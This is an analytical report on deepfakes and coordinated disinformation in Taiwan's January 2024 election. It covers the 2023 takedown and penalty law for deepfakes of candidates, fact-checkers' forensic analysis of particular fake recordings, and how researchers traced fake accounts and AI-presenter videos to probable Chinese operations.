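# Deepfakes and AI disinformation in Taiwan's January 2024 election

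## The election, its observers and the 2023 law on deepfakes of candidates

Taiwan elected a president and a legislature on 13 January 2024. During the campaign, fabricated recordings of politicians circulated on social media, where networks of fake accounts were also active. Investigators traced some of those accounts to the People's Republic of China (PRC), which claims the island as its territory. Seven months before the vote, Taiwan had changed its election laws to give candidates a way to get deepfakes of themselves taken down and to set longer prison terms for people who spread them.

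### The candidates and the result

Lai Ching-te, then vice president, stood for the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which had governed since 2016. Hou Yu-ih, the mayor of New Taipei, stood for the Kuomintang (KMT), the largest opposition party. Ko Wen-je, a former mayor of Taipei, stood for the Taiwan People's Party (TPP), which he had founded in 2019.

The parties differ most over China, though more about the means than the goal. *The Political Split at the Heart of Taiwan’s Struggle against Foreign Disinformation* (Börjesson and Chen, 2024) describes a tacit agreement among them to keep the status quo, with neither formal independence nor unification. The DPP, the party closest to the idea of a separate Taiwanese nation, seeks security through ties with the United States and other democracies, and has had no channel to Beijing since 2016. The KMT wants dialogue with Beijing and argues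 that Taiwan cannot rely on Washington alone. Ko tried to take a position between them, adopting the DPP's language about Chinese "cognitive warfare" but sharing the KMT's wish to resume dialogue.

Lai won with 40 percent of the vote, against 33 percent for Hou and 26 percent for Ko. A plurality is enough to win the presidency. The DPP lost its majority in the legislature, where the KMT took 52 of the 113 seats, the DPP 51, the TPP 8 and independents 2.

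This split makes it harder to agree on what disinformation is. Fact-checkers had linked stories about an imminent war to foreign operations, while Hou campaigned as the man who could prevent a war. Börjesson and Chen think both concerns can be legitimate. The KMT and the TPP accused the DPP of painting its opponents red, or tying them to Beijing to discredit them.

### The observers and their terms

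Much of the evidence about the campaign comes from five bodies. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese non-profit research group, studies Chinese influence operations and the accounts used in them. The Taiwan FactCheck Center employs journalists to check claims circulating online. 陳, 馬 and colleagues explain in *【謠言風向球】選務謠言劇本大公開* that, to check rumours of vote-rigging, these journalists look up the election rules, interview political scientists and polling staff, and verify the pictures. Taiwan AI Labs, a private research institute, uses machine learning to find clusters of accounts whose activity is suspiciously synchronised. The Investigation Bureau, an agency of the Ministry of Justice, examines suspect recordings and looks for the people behind them. The Central Election Commission runs national elections and deals with platforms over election content.

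The Criminal Investigation Bureau, which examines recordings for candidates under the new law, is part of the police, not the Ministry of Justice.

A deepfake is a recording made or altered with machine learning to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. A cheap fake misleads through ordinary editing or by presenting real footage in a false context. An AI presenter is a computer-generated person who reads a script on video and need not look like anyone real. An influence operation is an organised, concealed effort to sway public opinion, in this case mainly by actors linked to the PRC.

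### How a candidate gets a deepfake removed

An early draft from the Ministry of the Interior would have let police ask a platform to take down a deepfake, the Taipei Times reported in December 2022. Under the version that the legislature passed on 26 May 2023, the candidate has to make the request. The DPP used the majority it still held then to pass the government's bill, according to a Taiwan News report on another part of the bill, a ban on candidates with certain criminal convictions. The president promulgated the amendments on 9 June.

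Article 47-3 of the Presidential and Vice Presidential Election and Recall Act (*總統副總統選舉罷免法*, 2023) sets out the procedure for removing deepfakes of candidates in presidential elections. The drafters' reasons are in the explanatory notes of *總統副總統選舉罷免法部分條文修正草案條文對照表*, a table comparing the old and new text.

Candidates and prospective candidates may apply under the procedure from the day the election is officially announced until the day before the vote, and only about recordings of themselves. The Central Election Commission announced the 2024 presidential election on 12 September 2023, so applications were open from that day to 12 January 2024. The explanatory notes limit the term "prospective candidate" to people who have permission from the Control Yuan, the government's watchdog, to hold an account for political donations. Anyone who then fails to register as a candidate loses the right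 to apply.

The applicant fills in a form and pays the police to examine the recording. The police check whether it meets a two-part legal definition. Someone must have used computer synthesis or another technological method to fabricate the person's words or actions, and the result must be convincing enough to make others believe it. An obvious parody fails the second part. The reference to other methods seems to extend the definition beyond machine learning, so a skilful manual splice might legally count as a deepfake. Genuine footage with a false caption would not, because the person did say or do what it shows.

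If the police confirm the fake, the candidate sends the police finding and a written request to the broadcaster or platform, with a copy to the election commission. Within two days, a broadcaster must stop airing the recording and a platform must remove it or restrict access to it. Both must also keep a copy of the recording, the usage logs and the details of anyone who paid to run it. They must keep these records for six months or, if a lawsuit follows, until three months after the final judgment. Investigators need the records to find out who spread the fake.

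Article 96 sets the fines. A company that leaves the recording up faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about US$6,000 to US$320,000 at the time), and the authorities can fine it again if it misses a second deadline. A company that fails to keep the records faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$2 million, or twice the price of the advertisement.

Two points appear only in the notes. Because websites abroad may ignore a Taiwanese request, the drafters planned to have internet providers block access to them, as was already done with overseas scam calls. No one can appeal against the police finding, because Taiwanese administrative law treats it as information rather than a decision.

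The legislature amended the act for legislative and local elections, *公職人員選舉罷免法* (2026), in the same way. Article 51-3 of that act contains the removal procedure, Article 104 the prison terms and Article 110 the fines.

The law's weak point is that a platform can comply without removing a fake video before the polls close. Suppose someone posts a fake video of a presidential candidate on Tuesday 9 January 2024. The candidate applies to the police at once, the police confirm the fake on Thursday 11 January, and the removal request reaches the platform within the hour. Under the general rule for administrative deadlines, the day of receipt does not count, so the platform has until the end of Saturday 13 January, which is polling day. If it deletes the video that evening, after the polling stations have closed, it has complied. If the police laboratory took one more day, the deadline would fall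 on the day after the election. Article 47-3 sets no time limit for the police examination and leaves the details to the Ministry of the Interior.

### Prison terms for spreading falsehoods

Article 90 of the presidential election act punishes the people who spread the material. Anyone who spreads a falsehood to get a candidate elected or defeated, in a way that could harm the public or another person, faces up to five years in prison. That rule predates the amendments, which raise the maximum to seven years if the falsehood takes the form of a deepfake of a candidate. If the offender acted for profit, the sentence can rise by up to half, to a maximum of ten and a half years, and the court may add a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million. The drafters justified the heavier penalty by arguing that an ordinary rumour comes from a third party, whereas a deepfake seems to come from the candidate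 and is harder for viewers to judge.

Prosecutors explained how they read these clauses in *AI生成或深度偽造（Deepfake）影音、圖片、文字妨害選舉公正性案例研究*, a set of case studies from the research centre of the Supreme Prosecutors Office. The offender must have known that the content was invented, so someone who had reasonable grounds to believe it was true does not have the required intent. The prosecutor has to prove only a danger of harm, not that the fake did any damage or changed the result.

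The same study examines when a politician legally becomes a "candidate". The prevailing view is that this happens at registration, which took place between 20 and 24 November 2023. Under an older Supreme Court ruling, it happens only when the official campaign begins, which was 16 December for the presidency and 3 January 2024 for the legislature. Even on the prevailing view, Article 90 began to apply more than two months after the removal procedure did. A deepfake of Lai posted in October 2023 could therefore have led to a removal request but probably not to a charge under Article 90. Prosecutors would have had to rely on other offences, such as defamation or forgery.

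### What the removal procedure leaves out

Only candidates and prospective candidates can start the procedure, and only over fakes of themselves. It therefore does not cover other people whose face or voice might sway voters, such as the US congressman Rob Wittman, who appeared in one altered video, or AI presenters who imitate no one, like those in the "Secret History" videos about the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Candidates can apply only from the election announcement until the day before polling, so Ko could not have used Article 47-3 against a fake recording of his voice that came out in August 2023, some weeks before the announcement.

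People can still be prosecuted for spreading some of this material. The five-year clause in Article 90 covers falsehoods in any form, including a script read by an AI presenter, if the person who spread them meant to help or hurt a candidate. Before the vote, Chien's *Bureaus to be on disinformation alert* reported that prosecutors had opened an investigation into an AI imitation of Ko's voice.

Removal outside the procedure depends on cooperation. According to the Supreme Prosecutors Office, the public can report a suspected deepfake to the Criminal Investigation Bureau or the Investigation Bureau. If an examination confirms that it is a deepfake, officials can report it to the platform under the platform's own rules, or ask the Taiwan Network Information Center, which manages the island's domain names, to disable a website's address. The two-day deadline does not apply to such reports.

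The gap for people who are not candidates was still there two and a half years later. In July 2026 a video circulated with what seemed to be an AI copy of the voice of Lai, who was by then president and not running for office. A lawyer quoted in 中央社's *AI冒用總統聲音 法律專家：恐涉偽造文書等刑責* (2026) pointed out that deepfakes are not illegal as such, and listed general offences that might apply, including forgery, fraud and defamation.

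### How the authorities used the law in the 2024 campaign

Prosecutors began to organise in September 2023, with plans for an office in each of the six special municipalities, Taiwan's largest cities (Wang and Pan, *Six offices to be established to deal with cyberthreats*). The plans came amid reports that China was using AI to manipulate opinion before the vote. Börjesson and Chen describe the offices as investigation centres for AI-generated and deepfake disinformation. Later that month the Investigation Bureau announced that it had software to detect deepfakes and could get them off the web within 48 hours, according to FTV News' *Investigation Bureau cracks down on deepfakes ahead of 2024 election* (2023). That period applied to the bureau's own work and is separate from the two days that platforms have under Article 47-3, which start only after the police have finished. Prosecutors expected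 the worst of the disinformation between seven and three days before the vote and arranged for round-the-clock monitoring.

The best-documented removals are on TikTok. By 22 January 2024, nine days after the vote, the Central Election Commission had reported 105 videos to the company, according to the Taipei Times. TikTok had removed 54 and was still reviewing the other 51. Only 10 of the 105 reports came before polling day, so reporting can have done little to protect voters while they were deciding. The commission described the videos as suspected election misinformation, so they were not necessarily deepfakes. The newspaper added that election law entitles the government to request the removal of deepfakes of candidates, but under Article 47-3 the candidate makes that request. The TikTok figures are therefore better read as a sign of voluntary cooperation than as a test of the new procedure.

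Criminal enforcement is harder to judge. Chien and Chin, in *Prosecutor reveals election interference*, reported 2,938 alleged cases of election interference, but the figure includes illegal gambling and free trips for voters as well as disinformation. There seem to be no public figures for 2024 on how many recordings the police examined for candidates, or on charges and convictions over deepfakes. Without them, we cannot tell whether candidates rarely needed the procedure or found it too slow to be worth using.

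### Objections to the law

Yu (2024), in *Taiwan Counters FIMI*, a review of Taiwan's measures against foreign information manipulation, judges that unverified audio and cheap fakes had more impact in the 2024 elections than deepfake videos did. If so, the legislature concentrated on the lesser problem. Article 90's criminal clause still covers these other fakes, because it punishes every kind of falsehood and only punishes deepfakes more heavily. The removal procedure is less effective against them because it requires a positive police finding. If a muffled "leaked" recording is too poor for the police to determine whether it is fake, the candidate has nothing to send to the platform. Yu also complains that no one in Taiwan systematically reviews such laws once they are in force, and the missing figures for 2024 support this.

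The law also delays removal, because candidates cannot go straight to the platform and must first have the police examine the recording. A politician caught on tape has every reason to call the tape a fake, and the examination stops politicians from suppressing true recordings this way. That seems a good reason to keep the examination, but it does not justify giving platforms two days to act once the police have confirmed the fake.

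A third worry is the government's power over what stays online. When the government proposed wider controls over media and networks in a separate bill on defence mobilisation, the KMT objected that it would be both "a player and the referee". The deepfake procedure is much less open to that objection, because candidates of any party can start it and the police rule only on whether a recording is authentic. Still, the police answer to the government of the day, and neither the candidate nor the person who posted the recording can appeal. The fines also encourage platforms to remove recordings, since a platform risks NT$10 million for leaving a confirmed deepfake up but faces no penalty under the act for removing a genuine recording by mistake.

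### The 2026 local elections

The law's second test was the next nationwide vote, the local elections of 28 November 2026. On 3 June the Supreme Prosecutors Office told every district prosecutors' office to set up a centre for major disinformation cases, with the Taipei office in charge of deepfakes of national importance. According to Central News Agency's *Taiwan to Set Up Deepfake Response Centers for Year-End Local Elections* (2026), prosecutors may publish corrections, notify platforms, or have the Criminal Investigation Bureau arrange for a website's address to be disabled. The main burden still falls on candidates, who pay for the examination themselves and send the request to the platform, now on a standard form from the Central Election Commission.

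In July Hsu Hsin-ying, a KMT legislator who was running for magistrate of Hsinchu County, attacked these preparations in the legislature. According to 李 (2026), in *揭「AI深偽抹黑」鑑識漏洞 徐欣瑩憂恐動搖年底選舉*, she made two complaints. The first was that new police teams against disinformation would have to decide within hours what counts as a malicious falsehood, which takes judges months, and that the teams might end up serving one party. This concerns rumours in general more than deepfakes, where the police face a technical question. The second complaint is central to the removal procedure. Only the central Criminal Investigation Bureau has the software, while thousands of local candidates would turn to their nearest police station. Hsu asked what would happen if a hundred cases came in on one day in the last week.

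Candidates used the rules. In September the team of Chen Su-yueh, the DPP's candidate for magistrate of Changhua County, reported to the police a deepfake running as a paid advertisement on social media, and at the same time demanded its removal within two days (劉, 2026, *控AI深偽影片抹黑 陳素月競選團隊報案*). As Article 51-3 is worded, that demand was premature, because the two days start only when the platform receives a request with the police finding attached. In Yunlin County, prosecutors opened a case over an AI-made video about the private life of another candidate, Liu Chien-kuo, which had spread through local chat groups (三立新聞網, 2026, *AI深偽造假「劉建國情史」網路瘋傳！雲檢要查了*).

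By 16 November police had taken on 251 cases of disinformation about this election, compared with 173 for the local elections of 2022, according to Newtalk新聞's *全國選舉假訊息共受理251件 直轄市長占14件* (2026). Nearly a third concerned races for village or borough chief, and only 14 the mayors of the six big cities. Some news reports did not clearly separate deepfakes from other disinformation. 三立新聞網's *候選人根本沒說過！AI深偽影片盯上選舉 警狂抓「219件、176人送辦」* (2026) put a count of 219 cases under a headline about deepfakes, though the number almost certainly covers disinformation of every kind.

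The interior ministry's totals of 3 December count disinformation cases and deepfakes separately. 林 (2026), in *選舉期間警受理假訊息316案 移送188件、多集中FB與Threads*, reports 316 disinformation cases, of which police had sent 188, involving 249 people, to prosecutors. Police identified 21 deepfakes, 13 of them in cases under the election act. Those cases were then days or months old, too recent to show much about how courts will apply the seven-year clause. But 21 deepfakes in a whole campaign is far fewer than Hsu's hundred a day. The ministry counted confirmed fakes, not applications, so its figure does not show how long candidates waited for an answer.

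## What fact-checkers and forensic examiners found in individual recordings

The evidence on deepfakes in the 2024 campaign consists of a handful of recordings that fact-checkers and government examiners analyzed individually. The checkers found the original footage for some recordings and could show the changes, but for others they had only a voice or a blurred figure to work with.

### The leaked voice of Ko Wen-je

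At 8 p.m. on 16 August 2023, several newsrooms received an email with a 58-second audio file. The sender promised an inside story about Lai's visit to the United States. In the file, which supposedly came from an internal meeting, a voice like Ko's criticised the visit. Li's analysis for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, *Seeing is not believing* (2023), reports that the voice claimed Lai's team had paid people 800 dollars each to attend a welcoming party. *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election*, by Hung, Fu and colleagues, adds that the voice accused Lai of embezzlement and deliberately delaying a trade agreement.

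Ko's party immediately denied that he had said any of this and reported the file to the authorities. A fact-checking organisation consulted outside experts, who could not say with confidence whether the recording was forged. On 25 August, nine days after the email, the Investigation Bureau announced that it was very probably a deepfake. Li and Hung and colleagues report that conclusion but not the test behind it, so outsiders have little means of checking it. The broadcaster TVBS had been cautious with the file, on the principle of verifying such material before reporting it.

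### How the Lai alliance video was checked

In November the KMT and the TPP were negotiating a joint presidential ticket and quarrelling over whether Hou or Ko should lead it. An obscure YouTube account with no information about its owner posted a video in which Lai appeared to say that the two parties represented mainstream opinion in Taiwan and that their candidates would make a good team, whoever led the ticket.

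The Taiwan FactCheck Center compared the video with several news outlets' recordings and found that the pictures came from a live broadcast of Lai on 16 November. It then compared the words and found that the forger had cut out the negatives. In the original, Lai said that the two parties did not represent the mainstream, that neither man was fit to lead Taiwan, and that they would not make a good combination whoever came first.

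The checkers then found that the picture had many obvious cuts and that Lai's lips did not match the sound, so the forger may have worked on picture and sound separately. The voice resembled Lai's but was lower, sounded slightly artificial and overlapped with itself in places. Experts told the Center that someone could have made or altered the voice with AI tools.

The comparison of words is by far the strongest evidence, because anyone can play the two versions side by side and hear that Lai said the opposite, whatever software the forger used. The voice analysis shows only that the voice could have been synthetic, so we can be surer that the video is false than that it is a deepfake. Deleting a "not" takes only ordinary editing, which by itself would make the video a cheap fake. Since the voice was probably synthetic too, the video is probably a mixture of cheap fake and deepfake.

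The method depends on finding an original, so an invented leak is harder to detect than an altered public speech. Ko's supposed remarks came from a private meeting that nobody else had recorded, so the examiners had no original for comparison and had to judge the file by its sound alone.

Dates sometimes help expose a fake. In a later case, the Taiwan FactCheck Center traced a fake of Yu Shyi-kun, the former speaker of the legislature, to an interview from May 2023. In the fake, Yu complained about Wang Yi-chuan's conduct in the legislature, but Wang did not become a legislator until December 2024.

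### Xi Jinping, "immoral Lai" and Rob Wittman

In December 2023 a TikTok video showed the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, telling the Taiwanese to cherish their right to vote and not to mess it up. The Center traced the video to 2018 news footage in which Xi talked about talent and innovation and did not mention Taiwan. A thin line across Xi's forehead and irregularities around the edge of his face suggested that the footage had been altered, and the Center judged that someone had most likely used deepfake technology to change his expression and lip movements.

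The video seems to have started as a joke. One of the first accounts to post it regularly mocked Xi, and tagged it with a phrase about humiliating "Bao", or "bun", a nickname for Xi among Chinese internet users. Other users then reposted it with new captions, presenting it as a sign of Xi's goodwill towards the election and support for the KMT and TPP candidates. These captions turned the joke into disinformation, so examining the file alone could not have shown how people were using it.

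More AI-made videos appeared in the last month of the campaign. Li (2024), in *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, describes one that circulated on YouTube and Facebook, in which a voice very like Lai's called itself "immoral Lai" and said the DPP was full of scandals. A Taiwanese listener could guess that the recording was fake, because it was absurd that a candidate would say this about himself and no news outlet had reported the remark. The Center also sent the recording to forensic experts and, after their analysis, concluded that the voice was synthetic.

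Such a listener had far fewer clues in the video of Rob Wittman, a Republican congressman from Virginia and vice chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. The video, from late December, seemed to show him endorsing Lai and his running mate, Hsiao Bi-khim. It probably first appeared on a private TikTok account, then spread to Reddit, Facebook and PTT, a popular Taiwanese forum. Facebook posts presented it as the first time the United States had taken sides in the election.

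The Center traced the footage to a 2022 interview with WUSA 9, a Washington-area television station, in which Wittman discussed the war in Ukraine and called for more economic sanctions on Russia. The forger had dubbed a synthetic voice over it. The voice did not sound like Wittman's, and his lips sometimes did not match the words, but few people in Taiwan know how he speaks or what he would plausibly say about their politics. Viewers therefore could not recognize the fake by its absurdity, as they could with "immoral Lai", and would have had to search in English to find the original interview.

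It is also unclear whom the forger meant to help by dubbing in words that Wittman never said. An American endorsement might have reassured voters who wanted close ties with Washington, or it might have fed suspicion that the United States was meddling.

### Recordings that nobody could settle

On 3 January 2024, ten days before the vote, DPP legislator Lo Chih-cheng said that a sex video circulating online, showing a man who looked like him, was a deepfake (Focus Taiwan's *ELECTION 2024/DPP lawmaker claims to have fallen victim to deep fake porn* (2024)). He had reported it to the Investigation Bureau and blamed a Chinese campaign to influence the elections, according to Taipei Times' *AI Labs reports surge in disinformation*. Lai called Lo a victim.

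The video had first appeared on a foreign pornographic site, and other people then linked it to Lo. Hung and colleagues point out that this made it hard for his campaign to refute the claim or get the video taken down. Prosecutors closed the case in August 2024 because the IP addresses were abroad and they could not identify who had spread the video, according to the news headlines gathered in OECD's *Foreign deepfake video targeting Taiwanese candidate Luo Zhizheng sparks election controversy* (2024). There seems to be no public forensic finding on whether the video was fake.

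A similar video supposedly showed another DPP legislator, Hung Shen-han, paying for sex. Headlines in the OECD's *Foreign Deepfake Porn Videos Target Taiwanese Legislators in Election Interference* (2024) report his reply that the man in the video had no beard and was much thinner than he was. If he was right, the video may have been made without AI, since someone could have put his name on footage of another man.

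Police examined a 2023 video of a man resembling Cheng Wen-tsan, then vice premier, entering a hotel room with a woman. Cheng denied being the man and asked his lawyer to sue for defamation. According to the Taipei Times commentary *Deepfakes pose risk for the election*, the Criminal Investigation Bureau ran the video through two detection programs. Deepware found no sign of a deepfake because the resolution was too poor. Sensity gave a 65 percent likelihood that the video was a deepfake, though the commentary later gives the figure as 60 percent. The police declared the result inconclusive because the programs disagreed.

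Even without the disagreement, a score of 60 or 65 percent would do little to establish whether a recording is fake. A detection program learns patterns from known fakes and genuine recordings, and its score shows how closely a new recording resembles the fakes. The score's reliability depends on how often the program errs and how common fakes are among the recordings it examines. Suppose a program gives a high score to 65 of every 100 deepfakes but also to 35 of every 100 genuine videos. If half the videos sent to the police are deepfakes, a video with a high score has a 65 percent chance of being fake, but if only one in ten is a deepfake, the chance falls to about 17 percent.

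Hsu Chih-chung is a machine-learning researcher whose team tested suspect videos for the Taiwan FactCheck Center. In the Center's *Deepfake掀起的新科技犯罪風暴 專家教你4招肉眼破解技巧*, he explains that publicly available tools usually give a score rather than a firm verdict, partly because there are so many deepfake techniques. He adds that forgers often lower the quality of their videos on purpose to hide the flaws. Genuine videos also lose quality as people copy and repost them, so a blurred picture is weak evidence either way.

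Detection programs may also miss deception that doesn't involve AI. A contributor to the volunteer fact-checking site Cofacts, who signs as E, quotes an analysis of the Cheng material by the magazine Mirror Weekly. Its photographers and designers brightened two clips and thought they could make out three different men, at least two women and clear signs of splicing. They could not tell whether anyone had also used deepfake technology. This evidence is second-hand and much weaker than a laboratory finding. But if the magazine was right, the material was misleading whether or not a detector found traces of AI.

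This uncertainty can also help a politician who calls a genuine recording a deepfake. If the police find the copy too poor to judge, his supporters can go on believing him. The excuse becomes more plausible as more people hear about deepfakes. Nothing in the public record shows that Lo or Cheng did this, but a politician would deny the recording whether or not it was genuine, and an inconclusive test doesn't establish whether the denial is true.

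### Cheap fakes and the vote-rigging videos

Deepfakes were a small part of what the fact-checkers saw. Li reported on 25 December 2023 that most false pictures and videos about the election were still cheap fakes. The deepfakes mostly showed politicians making statements, while many of the cheap fakes concerned the voting process. Hung and colleagues report that Taiwan AI Labs examined the 200 videos that coordinated account groups on Facebook shared most, and suspected that AI had generated seven of them (3.5 percent).

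Spreading false claims of vote-rigging took little technology. Li (2024) reports in *Dissecting the false claims of electoral fraud* that nearly half of the fraud claims the Center debunked in the weeks before the vote repeated or resembled rumours from earlier elections, such as special ink and ballot boxes with secret openings. One widely shared video showed a legislator in 2018 questioning an election official about the removal of a safeguard in the count. The footage was real, but the authorities had since corrected the rule, with effect from 2020.

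Supposed eyewitness videos spread on polling day and afterwards. A fact-checker at the Center told Hung and colleagues that as many as 33 videos about voting had circulated during the election period. In one, captioned as fraud, a poll worker takes a stack of ballot papers out of a large black bag. Other posts showed tally sheets, or errors in televised running totals that the broadcasters had already corrected. The videos spread mainly on YouTube and TikTok, helped by influencers with large young followings, and compilations drew millions of viewers.

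The Center sorted the fraud claims by technique:

| Technique | What the maker of the claim does |
|---|---|
| Misleading | Distorts the meaning of something real |
| Fabrication | Invents something that does not exist |
| Flawed logic | Counts votes by a faulty method or mixes up figures |
| False context | Puts a real image in a setting where it does not belong |
| Manipulated content | Alters the image or other content itself |

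Most of the claims about the count misrepresented ordinary procedure or exaggerated mistakes that poll workers had quickly corrected. The maker of at least one TikTok video joined separate scenes of counting to make it look as if staff were adding votes for particular candidates. All the examples Li describes could have been made without AI.

A deepfake detector would not have helped with most of these videos, because the footage was genuine. The fact-checkers had to interview polling staff and party observers, work out which polling station each video showed, and compare the station's records with the figures from television and the Central Election Commission. This was slow work with 33 videos to check at once. It was possible because Taiwan counts its ballots in public and on paper, with each one held up for the room to see. Lo had no such records to compare with the video of him.

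The balance between deepfakes and cheap fakes may not have lasted. The Center found that from October 2024, users of Chinese video platforms produced large numbers of deepfakes of Taiwanese politicians and commentators. The low count of deepfakes in December 2023 therefore reflects one campaign, when the technology was at an early stage.

### Unseen fakes and unknown makers

Fact-checkers can examine only what they find or what someone sends them, so they are more likely to see a clumsy fake on a public page than a convincing one in a private chat group. The Center's finding that cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes is probably right for the material it saw, and the gap looks wide, but nobody knows how many good deepfakes passed as real. The counts also don't measure how many people saw each fake, and one widely watched deepfake could matter more than a dozen cheap fakes that few people opened.

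Examining a recording also rarely reveals who made it. The Center found it difficult to identify the makers of the vote-rigging claims, though many of the pictures seemed to come from people inside polling stations and the captions used colloquial Taiwanese phrasing. During the 2026 campaign, according to *散播沈伯洋收回扣深偽影音！ 桃檢火速起訴求刑1年* (詹, 2026), prosecutors charged a man in Taiwan who had reposted a deepfake of Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei. In the video, an imitation of Shen's voice confessed to taking kickbacks on American arms purchases. The man had downloaded it from a Facebook page and posted it on Threads, another social network, within about half an hour. Prosecutors arrested him, seized his phone and asked for a year in prison, but they described the maker of the fake as unknown.

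A forensic test cannot show whether any of these recordings changed a voter's mind. Lo lost his seat on 13 January, but not necessarily because of the video. To find out, someone would have had to ask his constituents whether they had seen it, whether they believed it and how they would otherwise have voted.

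## What the tracing of accounts showed about who spread the material

Researchers can rarely tell from a fake recording who made it, but they can examine the accounts that post it. Creation dates, posting histories and, often, stolen profile pictures showed that many accounts in the 2024 campaign were fake or worked together. Identifying who ran the accounts, known as attribution, required other evidence and was much less certain.

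### The "Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen"

In December 2023 an e-book of about 100,000 words appeared online, mixing facts about Tsai, the outgoing president, with rumours of corruption and promiscuity. Nobody has publicly identified the author, who used the pseudonym Lin Leshu. Ferenczy and Lau (2025), in *From Taipei to Brussels*, report more than 27,000 downloads. Lau works at Doublethink Lab, and their account draws on the group's August 2024 election report, *Artificial Multiverse*.

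Someone had put the e-book on Zenodo, an open repository for research data. From 2 January 2024, fake accounts flooded X, Facebook, Reddit, WeChat and TikTok with posts about it and sent the link to well-known Chinese-language commentators. AI presenters then read it out in videos in Mandarin, Cantonese and other Chinese languages. In *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, counted at least 490 YouTube videos about the e-book between 4 and 10 January. Ferenczy and Lau put the number of AI-generated versions at just over 20, so many of the 490 were probably copies.

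The makers used commercial tools. They edited some of the videos in CapCut, an app from TikTok's owner ByteDance. At least one presenter's face came from D-ID, an American company that offers it only to paying subscribers. Another video seems to have come from Weta365, an app by the Chinese firm Mobvoi. D-ID presumably had payment details for its customer, but outside researchers could not see them.

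On the morning of 9 January, the political scientist Austin Wang pointed out many accounts that seemed to be coordinating their uploads of the videos. Taiwan AI Labs' *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024) confirms the pattern, showing that most of the YouTube accounts were created between 5 and 8 January and had uploaded only "Secret History" videos. YouTube suspended the channels, so most lasted only a few days.

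### ASPI's case for Spamouflage

ASPI thinks Spamouflage, the large network of fake accounts linked to the Chinese state, was likely behind the campaign. It gives several reasons, some stronger than others.

The document was uploaded to Zenodo, which Spamouflage operators had used before for a paper claiming that Covid-19 came from the United States. The uploader had removed most of the file's metadata, but the rest showed that someone had written it in the Chinese version of WPS, a word processor that few people use outside mainland China. Ferenczy and Lau add that the text contains mistakes typical of converting simplified characters, the mainland script, into the traditional characters used in Taiwan. This evidence makes a mainland author likely, but it does not show that the author worked for the state, and anyone can upload a file to Zenodo.

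ASPI also found that accounts attacking Lai and his running mate, Hsiao Bi-khim, had taken part in earlier Spamouflage campaigns against the virologist Yan Limeng, the exiled businessman Guo Wengui and Chinese dissidents. This is the best evidence of a link to the network, because a Taiwanese partisan is unlikely to have spent the previous years harassing Beijing's critics abroad. The new YouTube channels had no such history, so their link to the network can be inferred only from what they posted and when.

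ASPI also points out that the accounts tended to post between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Beijing time. The hours suggest people at work, but they give almost no indication of where those people were, because Taiwan is in the same time zone.

Even if ASPI is right about the network, linking it to the Chinese state requires further evidence. ASPI relies on the US Department of Justice, which published internal messages connecting Spamouflage with Chinese law enforcement. Together, the evidence seems sound enough to call the spreading of the e-book a probable Chinese state operation, but it doesn't establish who wrote the book. Ferenczy and Lau note that Chinese state media, which usually join such campaigns, did not join this one.

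### The video about Lai's supposed mistresses

Another AI presenter, a woman, claimed on video that Lai had fathered children with mistresses. The story repeated rumours from about ten years earlier. The Taiwan FactCheck Center identified the presenter as computer-generated from her lip movements, her facial features and the blurred objects behind her.

The Center found 101 accounts that had posted, shared or commented on the video. Li reports that 98 of them had published their first posts between September and December 2022. Most had posted almost nothing else, and the few that had posted more had copied their pictures, comments and hashtags from other users. Whoever ran the accounts had therefore prepared them a year or more before the election, unlike the YouTube accounts for the "Secret History", which were new. Older accounts are more useful for this kind of work because platforms and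 suspicious readers often check when an account was opened.

The Investigation Bureau found that the AI-presenter videos first appeared on YouTube, Facebook and other sites. Facebook fan pages, some run by people in Cambodia and Myanmar, then boosted the videos, which ended up in local Taiwanese groups about entertainment, religion and community affairs. Readers of these groups do not expect political propaganda there and may never see a fact-checker's correction.

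Pages run from Cambodia and Myanmar suggest an organised foreign operation, but the operators could have been working for anyone who paid them. The evidence that the 101 accounts were fake is strong, but no comparably strong evidence has come out about who ordered the video.

### How Doublethink Lab watched the platforms

Doublethink Lab worked with fact-checkers, researchers and civic groups in a joint project called the Monitoring Hub. From 1 October 2023 to 31 January 2024 they went through the main platforms every day, including Facebook, Instagram, the Taiwanese forums PTT and Dcard, and the Chinese platforms Weibo and Xiaohongshu. Ferenczy and Lau list four things they looked for:

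- false information about the election or current events
- themes that matched the PRC's information warfare against Taiwan
- data suggesting that suspected PRC actors had helped spread the material
- coordinated activity by fake accounts

Analysts then judged whether an operation had come from abroad and whether the people involved had ties to the PRC.

Only the third criterion bears directly on attribution. A Taiwanese voter who sincerely believes that the DPP will provoke a war meets the second, and a domestic campaign team with many fake accounts could meet the fourth.

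A dispute over Indian workers shows how difficult it is to trace who spread such material. In September 2023 news broke that Taiwan might agree to let up to 100,000 Indian migrants work there. Posts on Taiwanese forums claimed that all 100,000 would come at once and that the island would become unsafe for women. The *Fujian Daily*, a Communist Party newspaper, reproduced such posts as evidence of public anger. On X, fake accounts posing as Taiwanese replied to Radio Free Asia's coverage, but they were identifiable because they wrote in simplified characters, which are not standard in Taiwan. A small street protest followed.

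In this case, Chinese media and probably Chinese fake accounts took part, but the proposal was real and much of the racism seems to have come from within Taiwan. Ferenczy and Lau accept that it is hard to attribute either the online anger or the protest to PRC actors. When Doublethink Lab's analysts presented their first findings on 19 January, they also said it was difficult to tell real public opinion from manipulation, according to Taiwan News.

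### How Taiwan AI Labs grouped accounts

Taiwan AI Labs first used software to find accounts that acted together, for instance by sharing the same link in the same Facebook group, repeating one another's comments or commenting early on new posts. It sorted these accounts into numbered "troll groups", which this report calls coordinated account groups. It then compared what each group wrote with the themes that Chinese state media were pushing that month.

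Coordinated accounts wrote about one in fifty comments in the week from 30 December to 6 January, according to a report by Taiwan AI Labs. The report's cover gives 3,495 such accounts, which wrote 41,733 of 2,232,393 comments (1.87 percent). Its body gives 3,279 accounts, which wrote 35,895 of 1,488,050 comments (2.4 percent). The report does not explain the difference. The cover figures are used here.

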